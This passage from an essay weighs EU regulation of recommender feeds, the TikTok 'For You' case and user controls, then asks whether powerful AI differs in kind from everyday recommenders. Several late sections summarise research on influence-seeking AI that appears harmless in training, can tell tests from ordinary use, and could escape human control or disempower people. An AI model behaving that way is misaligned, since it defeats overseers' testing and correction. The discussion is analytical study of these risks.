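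Consumer law protects "transactional decisions", a term that suggests purchases. According to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, the proposal explicitly counts continuing to use a service as one, which makes it directly relevant to feeds. Under the proposal, personal circumstances can make anybody vulnerable, so the law could protect a recently bereaved adult as well as a child.

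*From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that the proposal and the KIDS Act, a separate proposal on children's safety, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) objects that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction. It adds that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television.

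The objection is partly right, because calling a feature addictive implies that it causes addiction, and researchers have rarely tested features such as endless scrolling one at a time. But a law could protect people from designs that undermine their own plans without treating those people as ill. The self-control problems that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found matter whether or not they amount to a diagnosable illness.

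Other critics think the proposal is too weak. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* that it would give users a right to turn off addictive features. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users. The evidence on defaults supports this criticism.

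The table applies the wording of each rule to the three cases, though courts could disagree about the uncertain ones. The Commission has designated Google Maps as a very large platform, but a suggested route may not count as a recommendation under the DSA.

| Rule | Labelled eco-friendly route | "Customers also bought" | Feed that holds a viewer who wants to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 (applies now) | Legal | Legal, since significant harm is unlikely | Illegal only if it uses a banned technique or exploits a listed vulnerability, and significant harm is likely |
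| DSA, Article 25 (applies now) | Legal | Legal if honest. Consumer law covers a false heading | Possibly illegal, if the design impairs free decisions |
| DSA, Article 27 (applies now) | App may have to explain why this route comes first | Marketplace must explain its main criteria | Platform must explain its main criteria |
| DSA, Article 38 (applies now, very large platforms only) | No change needed if all drivers get the same routes | No change needed if all customers see the same list | Platform must offer a version without profiling |
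| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Legal if the label is accurate | Legal if honest, illegal if the heading misleads | Viewer could turn off addictive features, and a manipulative interface would be illegal |

### The case against TikTok's feed

TikTok is the closest real case to the viewer who cannot stop. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that the app's "For You" feed breaches the DSA. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, which can be harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image.

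Officials told reporters that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). In February, the Commission had already issued preliminary findings about TikTok's endless scroll, which it said could put users into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

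The November findings concern the duty of very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, so they do not depend on any definition of manipulation. The Commission says TikTok had identified some of the problems itself but had not analysed them properly or introduced adequate safeguards. Under this approach, regulators don't have to prove that the feed tricked a particular person or that anybody meant it to. But a company can't easily tell in advance how much risk reduction is enough.

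According to Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, the Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to recommend content, give more weight to users' stated preferences, and make its controls easier to reach. These changes would affect what the feed optimises for as well as its labels. TikTok calls the Commission's findings "fundamentally inaccurate". It can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could include a fine of up to 6 per cent of annual revenue.

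The experiments on YouTube's supposed rabbit hole provide little evidence for either side, because they measured political attitudes, while the Commission is concerned with the mental health of vulnerable people.

### Do user controls work?

Both the DSA and the proposed act rely partly on users to adjust the systems. Meta made this easier on 13 October 2026, when it introduced controls that let Facebook users describe in their own words what they want to see. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that people can add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt. A language model interprets the request, and Meta says recommendations can change within the same session.

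Typing "keep my local newspaper, but fewer disaster videos" is easier than finding the right menu, but Trattner explains that Facebook combines the request with its other signals about the user, so later behaviour may outweigh it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feed scores disaster videos at 0.6 for one user and gardening videos at 0.4. The request lowers the disaster score to 0.3, so gardening videos rank higher. If each disaster video the user then watches to the end adds 0.05, three of them raise the score to 0.45, and disaster videos rank higher again. The user may have watched them out of fear, or to check whether they were true.

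Other controls have narrower limits. On Threads, another Meta service, a written request expires after three days, according to PPC Land's *meta lets threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* reports that Instagram's topic controls do not let people ask for fewer ads.

There is little public evidence on how many people use such tools. About a quarter of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment already used X's chronological feed, but they were active users who had agreed to take part in research, so the share among all users could be quite different.

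The evidence on whether controls work is also mixed. The Commission considers measures such as TikTok's "not interested" button ineffective at reducing how often the app recommends harmful content, which TikTok disputes. Stronger controls, such as a chronological feed or a tool for limiting one's own use, reduced the time people spent on social media in the experiments described earlier. But researchers assigned people to the feed or offered them the tool, so the results are weak evidence of who would seek out either one unprompted.

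Trattner proposes testing controls over time, for example by checking whether a topic a user has excluded comes back before the agreed date. To measure a control's effect properly, a platform could show it to a random half of its users and compare how often the two halves see topics they had earlier said they did not want. The comparison should include people who ignore the control, because only a better default would protect them.

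Topic controls would do little for the viewer who wants to stop at midnight, since a feed of gardening videos can also keep them watching until two. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they want to spend on a service next month and having the recommender account for the answer. They also note a conflict of interest, since a platform that earns money from attention would be helping some of its users leave.

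## Is everyday AI influence different in kind from that of more powerful AI, or only in scale?

Someone who finds a feed's controls useless can still delete the app. Some researchers fear that people could eventually become unable to opt out of AI's influence, and they see recommenders as an early stage of that process. Others expect AI to remain a tool that people control, however capable it becomes.

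Whether the influence of everyday AI differs in kind from that of more powerful AI depends partly on the purpose of the comparison. For people trying to control these systems, a practical test is whether the safeguards for one would still work for the other. With a navigation app, drivers can ignore a suggested route, researchers can compare the app with and without a feature, and the company can undo a change. A more powerful system would differ from the app only in scale if it just needed more of these safeguards, but in kind if they stopped working.

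### What "scale" can mean

A system's influence can grow if it reaches more people, affects more of each person's decisions, or changes each decision more. It can also grow if the system adapts more closely to individuals, learns faster, or moves everybody in the same direction.

*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) names five features that AI has magnified in recommendations, which people used to get mainly from librarians, friends and advertisements. Recommenders are pervasive because nearly every online platform uses them, and persuasive because data about individuals make their suggestions more accurate. They are traceable because they leave a lasting record of suggestions and choices. The other two features are speed, because companies can retrain recommenders with little human oversight, and complexity, because users and products interact in huge numbers.

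| What can grow | Example | Closest of the five features |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | Facebook's voting message, which about 60 million people saw | Pervasiveness |
| Decisions per person | An app that plans every trip instead of a few on holiday | Pervasiveness |
| Strength per decision | A chatbot that argues for a book instead of just listing it | Persuasiveness |
| Personalisation | Alibaba's homepage with personal data instead of without | Persuasiveness and traceability |
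| Speed of learning | A feed that adjusts within one session | Speed and traceability |
| Uniformity | Identical AI agents that all choose the same road | Complexity, loosely |

Traceability isn't itself a kind of influence. A record of clicks lets a program learn how to steer people, but if the company shared the record, outsiders could also use it to check what the program had done. An accurate suggestion isn't necessarily persuasive, because it may only anticipate a choice the person would have made anyway, as Netflix's recommendations partly do.

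Uniformity needs separate attention because multiplying the other quantities does not account for it. Suppose two navigation apps each change 10,000 trips in a morning. One spreads the extra cars over 500 roads, 20 to each, and the other sends them all across one bridge. They have the same reach and change the same number of decisions, but only the second causes a traffic jam.

### The same problem with a stronger optimiser

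A recommender chooses what to show people, observes how they respond and adjusts its choices to increase a measure such as clicks. A more powerful AI system could work the same way, with better predictions and many more possible actions. On this view, whatever goes wrong when a program maximises clicks will also go wrong when a more powerful one maximises profits or a government's approval ratings.

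The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes a well-known version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). A campaign can learn by trial and error which messages win a person's vote, but not whether voting that way would help create the society the person wants, because there is no quick way to measure that. For similar reasons, reducing the number of reported crimes is easier than preventing crime, and increasing people's reported satisfaction is easier than helping them live well.

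Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, since it can search through a vast number of strategies for reaching any goal whose results can be measured. He expects that for a while people will notice the bad outcomes and correct the measures. But he thinks the systems will eventually become too complex to correct without more automated trial and error, which will also be aimed at something measurable. Society's direction will then depend less and less on what people intend. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, partly because they really will be getting richer.

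Today's systems fit the beginning of Christiano's gradual scenario better than the end. Clicks are an imperfect measure of what people value, and the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. But companies can still correct a measure when they want to, as Google did when it made its route planner account for congestion on certain roads. The forum post *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether the scenario is likely enough to worry about, pointing out that Christiano's argument assumes a much larger gap between measurable and unmeasurable goals for machine learning than for people and their institutions. Evidence that a recommender pursues a bad measure doesn't establish that the gap is larger for machine learning, because companies pursued imperfect measures such as quarterly sales long before they had recommenders.

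Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, offer an explanation that depends less on faulty measures. They argue that economies, cultures and governments give people roughly what they want partly because of deliberate action, such as voting and boycotts, but more importantly because these systems have always needed people's work and thought.

Their example is coffee, which a customer can buy because thousands of people, mostly acting in their own interest, grow, ship and brew it. They do so because the customer has money, which usually comes from doing useful work. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour. If AI did most of the work, most people would lose their main source of income and, with it, their influence over what the economy produces.

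Something similar could happen to governments. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to be less responsive to them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of states funded by AI profits. Redistributing those profits would help people buy things, but would also make them dependent on a state that no longer needed them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which would make these changes harder to resist. People might end up living comfortably but deciding little or, in a worse outcome, unable to obtain basic necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

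Kulveit and colleagues list product recommendation, automated trading and logistics among the few areas where people have already delegated economic choices. They also see an early warning in culture, where companies have used recommenders and repeated testing to make content more addictive, and creators cater to the algorithms' quirks.

This makes the recommender a good example of delegated choice but a poor example of what Kulveit and colleagues fear most, because the companies that use it still depend on people. Netflix needs subscribers who have money and want to watch something, and a shop can't sell kettles to people with no income. More or better recommendations don't remove that dependence, though replacing workers might. The evidence on recommenders therefore bears on only part of the argument, and large effects on what people watch would not show that viewers' work was about to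 lose its value.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they also share the assumption that AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. The mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe could start working well before AI can do every job. But it would stop at the jobs AI couldn't do, and people who still did valuable work would keep some bargaining power.

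### When more of the same has a different effect

Greater scale could itself produce a difference in kind, and Yeung's idea of the hypernudge suggests one way. A nudge is by definition easy to avoid. If software keeps revising a suggestion until the person gives in, each version may still be easy to refuse, but the whole series may not be. The series would then no longer count as a nudge, even though each version does.

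It is unclear whether existing hypernudges work like this. Personalisation added only 0.4 points to the effect of a political conversation, and people who saw more of a covert chatbot's arguments were not more persuaded. To do so, a service would have to get a much larger effect from a series of nudges than their separate effects would suggest, and no experiment in this field has clearly shown that.

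The case that scale can create a difference in kind is stronger for collective effects, such as the extra congestion that navigation apps may cause once enough drivers use them. This congestion can arise without any change in the software or in how each driver responds to it.

A feedback loop can also produce a new pattern without more users. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation by Ensign and colleagues of software that sends police to the districts where it predicts the most crime. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but one has 11 recorded crimes and the other has 10. The software sends officers to the first district, where they find another crime, so the count becomes 12 to 10. The next day it sends them there again. If only the officers' discoveries enter the records, the second district's count stays at 10, and the data seem to confirm that the first is more dangerous.

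Ensign and colleagues could correct this by changing how the software treated crimes that officers had found because it had sent them there. A pattern that nobody intended, and that no single prediction reveals, may have a fairly simple remedy. Similarly, if fewer drivers followed a navigation app that causes congestion, or the app spread them across more routes, traffic would mostly return to its earlier state.

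Scale can therefore change what a system does to a city without giving the software any new ability. Judged by which safeguards work, this is a difference in kind for some purposes. A driver's freedom to refuse a recommendation does little about a jam caused by everybody else, so the city needs a collective remedy. But researchers can still test the software, and the company or the city can change what happens on the roads.

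### Abilities that a ranked list lacks

Unlike a ranked list, a more powerful system might also be able to plan over months or years, compose its own arguments, use knowledge of its own situation, and act without waiting for a person to choose. Existing systems already do some of this to a limited degree.

| Ability | Existing system in between | What can grow smoothly | Where a threshold might lie |
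|---|---|---|---|
| Planning over long periods | Recommenders that learn from a whole session of clicks | The number of future steps that count | A different plan becomes the best one |
| Composing arguments | Chatbots that write several replies and send the one with the highest predicted persuasion | How far opinions move | The system can offer options that nobody wrote or approved |
| Modelling its own situation | Route planners that allow for drivers who will refuse their advice | The accuracy of the predictions | The system can tell a test from ordinary use |
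| Acting without a human choice | Shopping agents that ask before they pay | The share of steps that need no approval | Nobody can check an action before it takes effect |

A gradual increase in how far ahead a program plans can produce a sudden change in what it does. In the earlier example of a curious viewer, the program switched to the talk show that changed the viewer's tastes when it planned over nine recommendations instead of eight.

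AI has so far become more persuasive gradually. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added 1.6 points to its effect on opinions. But unlike a ranking program, a chatbot composes each argument as it goes, so an editor or regulator can't inspect it beforehand as they could a catalogue of films. That safeguard is lost even if the argument is no more persuasive than one written by a person, although software can check some replies automatically.

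A powerful AI's knowledge of its own situation could undermine a more important safeguard, which is testing. An experiment on a ranking program is informative because the program does the same thing whether or not a researcher is measuring it. In the second half of *What failure looks like*, Christiano worries about systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would perform well in training because that is a good way to be given influence. If its developers then rewarded systems that seemed harmless, they might only teach it to seem that way.

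The route planner in the table falls far short of this. It predicts how drivers will respond to its advice, but its task doesn't require it to distinguish a trial from ordinary use. Christiano also says he doesn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. He finds it very plausible that this would happen by default, but he also notes that training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it became sophisticated enough to gain from pretending.

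The clearest difference in kind arises when software acts by itself. Most of the experiments on nudges and recommendations measured how much software changed the probability that a person would do something. The effects were often small because people could ignore the suggestion, and usually did. An AI agent that buys a kettle without asking makes the choice itself, rather than raising the probability of that choice by 2 percentage points. The modest results of the nudge trials are therefore little help in predicting how much influence such an agent would have.

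A shopping agent does not control its customer just by choosing for them. Somebody who asks for the cheapest quiet kettle and gets it has given up little besides the work of choosing. The risk is that the agent does something the customer would not have wanted and nobody notices. The customer can return a bad kettle, but an agent that approved loans or managed a power station could do damage before anybody looked at its decision.

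Christiano thinks the combination of these abilities could turn a gradual loss of control into a sudden one. While people can still correct failures, systems that seek influence have a reason to remain useful and look harmless. They lose that reason once so much depends on automation that people could not recover from many systems failing together. A war or cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as a build-up of small disruptions that weakens society until a critical event causes a catastrophe.

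Christiano's view of the timing has changed since the 2019 essay. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gives a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He also thinks that people could find it very hard to compete with or control a system trained entirely inside a data centre. If so, dependence on everyday AI matters less to the outcome, because a powerful system wouldn't have to wait for people to hand over their decisions. Christiano had already written in 2019 that faster progress would make widespread use before a crisis less likely. The forecast is one expert's judgement, but it shows that somebody can take the gradual story seriously without expecting events to follow it.

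### The case for modest effects and slow change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that powerful AI will need exceptional treatment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, both of which transformed society. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and expect its largest effects to take decades.

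Their reasoning starts from the steps between an invention and its effects. Researchers improve a model, companies build products from it, people start using them, and organisations eventually rearrange their work. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan illustrates the last step with factories. Owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. They took about 40 years to work out that electric power could go wherever it was needed, which let them reorganise the whole factory around the assembly line.

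If each step takes time, better models alone won't transform society overnight. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor summarise one of their essays as arguing that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. People would have many chances to change course through company policies, professional standards and laws. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still hold that organisations will limit the pace of change more than technology does, though they expect AI to keep improving quickly.

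Much of the evidence fits this view, including the small gains from two months of improvements at Netflix. The covert political assistant illustrates it especially well, because how people used the product limited its effect more than the technology did.

But the argument about slow adoption is weaker for products that people already use, because most of the steps that are supposed to take years are already complete when a company updates a recommender. A factory owner had to buy machines and retrain workers before electricity made much difference. X can change the weights in its feed without its users having to adopt anything new, and Google switched the routing in ten cities back and forth from day to day.

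Narayanan and Kapoor make a related exception for deliberate misuse. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) responds to the writer Derek Thompson. He accepts their view of the economy but thinks AI's dangers are abnormal because even its developers can't foresee them. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adapt. They propose building resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, for example by helping hospitals and schools find weaknesses in their computer systems before attackers do.

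They admit that governments have done too little of this, and the record with feeds is not encouraging either. Facebook was already selecting posts for its users in 2015, but EU regulators didn't directly challenge a major platform's engagement-based recommender until 2026. Slow institutions can delay a technology's harm by adopting it late, but they can also delay the remedy, and feeds were adopted before the remedy came.

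One of Narayanan and Kapoor's more specific predictions also looks doubtful. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) repeats their forecast that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Since then, AI has moved opinions further than champion debaters did and raised three times as much extra money as professional fundraisers. These results don't refute the prediction, because giving to charity isn't clearly against a donor's interests, and Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind teams of people with simple tools. But the results make it hard to assume that AI won't become much more persuasive than skilled people.

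In the 2026 talk, Narayanan says the framework applies unless some future discontinuity intervenes, such as AI that improves its own successors, though he doubts that even this would quickly put everybody out of work. The argument gives good reasons to expect obstacles between a new ability and its effects, but it doesn't show that those obstacles will remain if a system can act to remove them.

### Why small steps don't settle the matter

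A series of steps that each look small could lead from a road map to an AI system that runs a transport company. An app lists three routes, then preselects one, then changes the route without asking. Next, software chooses the routes for a fleet of delivery vans, then decides which orders to accept, and finally which drivers to hire. If no step changes the kind of system, the last may seem to be only a larger version of the first.

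The economist Tyler Cowen (2026) touches on this problem in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind. He starts from the ship of Theseus, an old puzzle about a ship whose planks are replaced one by one, and calls strong AI "a continuum rather than a discrete point". He may well be right, but things on the same continuum can still be very different.

The mistake in the argument is to treat a difference too small to notice as no difference at all. Each step in the transport example changes who decides something, and the changes add up. Similarly, nobody becomes an adult by getting one day older, yet adults differ from children in ways that matter for contracts, marriage and voting. A society can draw a useful line where no natural one exists, as it does with the voting age, even though somebody a week below the limit is much like somebody a week above it.

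A gradual change can also have an abrupt effect. Each year, a company might halve the time its staff spend checking an automated system, from 40 hours a week to 20, 10 and then 5, without any obvious change in the results. If finding a serious fault takes eight hours, staff lose the ability to find one when their time falls from 10 hours to 5. The company might not learn this until a fault occurs.

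The reverse inference also fails. Even if a system in full control of an economy would be catastrophic, it doesn't follow that a recommender, as an early step on the same path, does a small share of that harm. A tenth of a lethal dose of a drug may do no harm, or may even cure an illness. Anyone who thinks product recommendations are dangerous has to show what harm they do now, or how they make later steps more likely.

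A more useful question is which properties change as AI becomes more powerful, and at what point the safeguards stop working. By that standard, an app that lists three routes and an app that preselects one are similar, since the driver can refuse both. Software that hires and fires the drivers is very different, even if engineers built it by extending the app, because the people most affected can't decline its decisions and the company may have nobody left who could make them instead.

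### From following directions to handing over decisions

Millions of people follow route advice, but that doesn't show they will let AI make bigger decisions, because route choice is an unusually favourable case. The app's goal largely matches the driver's, a bad suggestion usually adds a few minutes to the trip, and the driver soon finds out whether the advice worked. It may take years to find out that advice about a career or a marriage was wrong, and even then nobody knows how the alternative would have turned out.

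People don't follow route advice very closely either, especially on trips they know well. That is little reassurance about larger decisions, because people often know less about a medical treatment or an investment they are choosing than about their own commute. In the British trial of personal advice, over 60 per cent of people reported following high-stakes advice.

Competition between organisations may matter more than a person's willingness to follow advice. Kulveit and colleagues expect much of the pressure to fall on organisations, which may delegate decisions to AI because their competitors do. Suppose delivery firms charge £5 a parcel and spend £4.80 on each one when staff check the software's decisions. Dropping the checks saves 30 pence a parcel. The first firm to do so can cut its price to £4.70 and still earn 20 pence a parcel. A firm that keeps the checks must then either lose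 customers or match the new price and lose 10 pence on every parcel. Its managers might drop the checks even if they don't trust the software.

The evidence that drivers sometimes ignore an app is therefore not very reassuring, because they lose a few minutes at most by doing so. A firm that ignores a cheaper way of working could go out of business, unless the checks it keeps prevent failures that would cost more than dropping the checks would save.

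Reliance on a tool becomes harder to reverse when people lose the skills they would need to do without it. Navigation may be an example, though the evidence for a general loss is weak. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan describes a "dependence spiral" in which somebody uses AI for tasks they haven't mastered and so loses what little skill they had. Kulveit and colleagues add that the loss can begin before AI is able to do the work. If students and employers expect software to take over a profession, they have less reason to invest in training for it, which makes the takeover more likely.

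The alternative may also disappear. Say a bookshop has 1,000 customers and needs 400 to stay open. Each year, 100 of them switch to an online shop with good recommendations. After six years the bookshop has 400 left, and in the seventh it falls to 300 and closes. If 200 former customers then decide that they preferred the bookshop, they and the 300 who stayed would be enough to support one. But they can't return gradually, the way they left, because somebody would first have to find premises, staff and stock for a new shop.

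Delegation on a large enough scale could also create opposition to reversing it. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagines people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then, he says, people would have no other way of getting the work done, and the system would be powerful enough to stop them from taking the work back. Even without resistance from AI, companies that profit from automation and customers who enjoy lower prices could oppose returning the work to people.

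It also matters who can reverse a change. Google could end its ten-city experiment whenever it liked, but a person living beside one of the alternative roads could not. Even a company can't always undo a system's effects by turning it off. X's ranked feed may be an example, since switching it off did not reverse its apparent effect on political opinions.

Reliance stays reversible if people keep using and maintaining the alternative. Narayanan advises mastering a task before using AI for it, and not treating an AI agent as a black box that delivers results. An organisation could similarly run without its software for a day every few months to test whether staff can still work without it. But that costs money, and the delivery firm in the example can't afford it unless its competitors do the same.

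A law that applies to everybody can remove that disadvantage. The EU's rule that very large platforms must offer recommendations without profiling is a modest example. Few people may use the option, but the rule requires platforms to keep a working alternative, which makes it easier for users or regulators to change their minds. Leonia had another option, closing its streets, because the borough still controlled its own roads.

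Narayanan and Kulveit disagree less about this than their reputations suggest. Narayanan says that a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy even if the AI were aligned, meaning that it did what people wanted. Kulveit and colleagues also think that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. Narayanan and Kulveit differ over whether people can refuse that future. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) argues that nothing about the technology forces companies to automate everything, and that they could develop it to help people work instead. Kulveit and colleagues argue, in effect, that companies and governments that hold back will lose out to those that don't.

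Neither side can settle this with evidence about navigation apps or recommenders, because those systems have so far mostly left the final choice to a person. Automated trading, dispatch and purchasing are closer to the disputed case. Researchers can check whether firms in those areas that keep people in charge survive, and whether any firm that handed over its decisions has managed to take them back.
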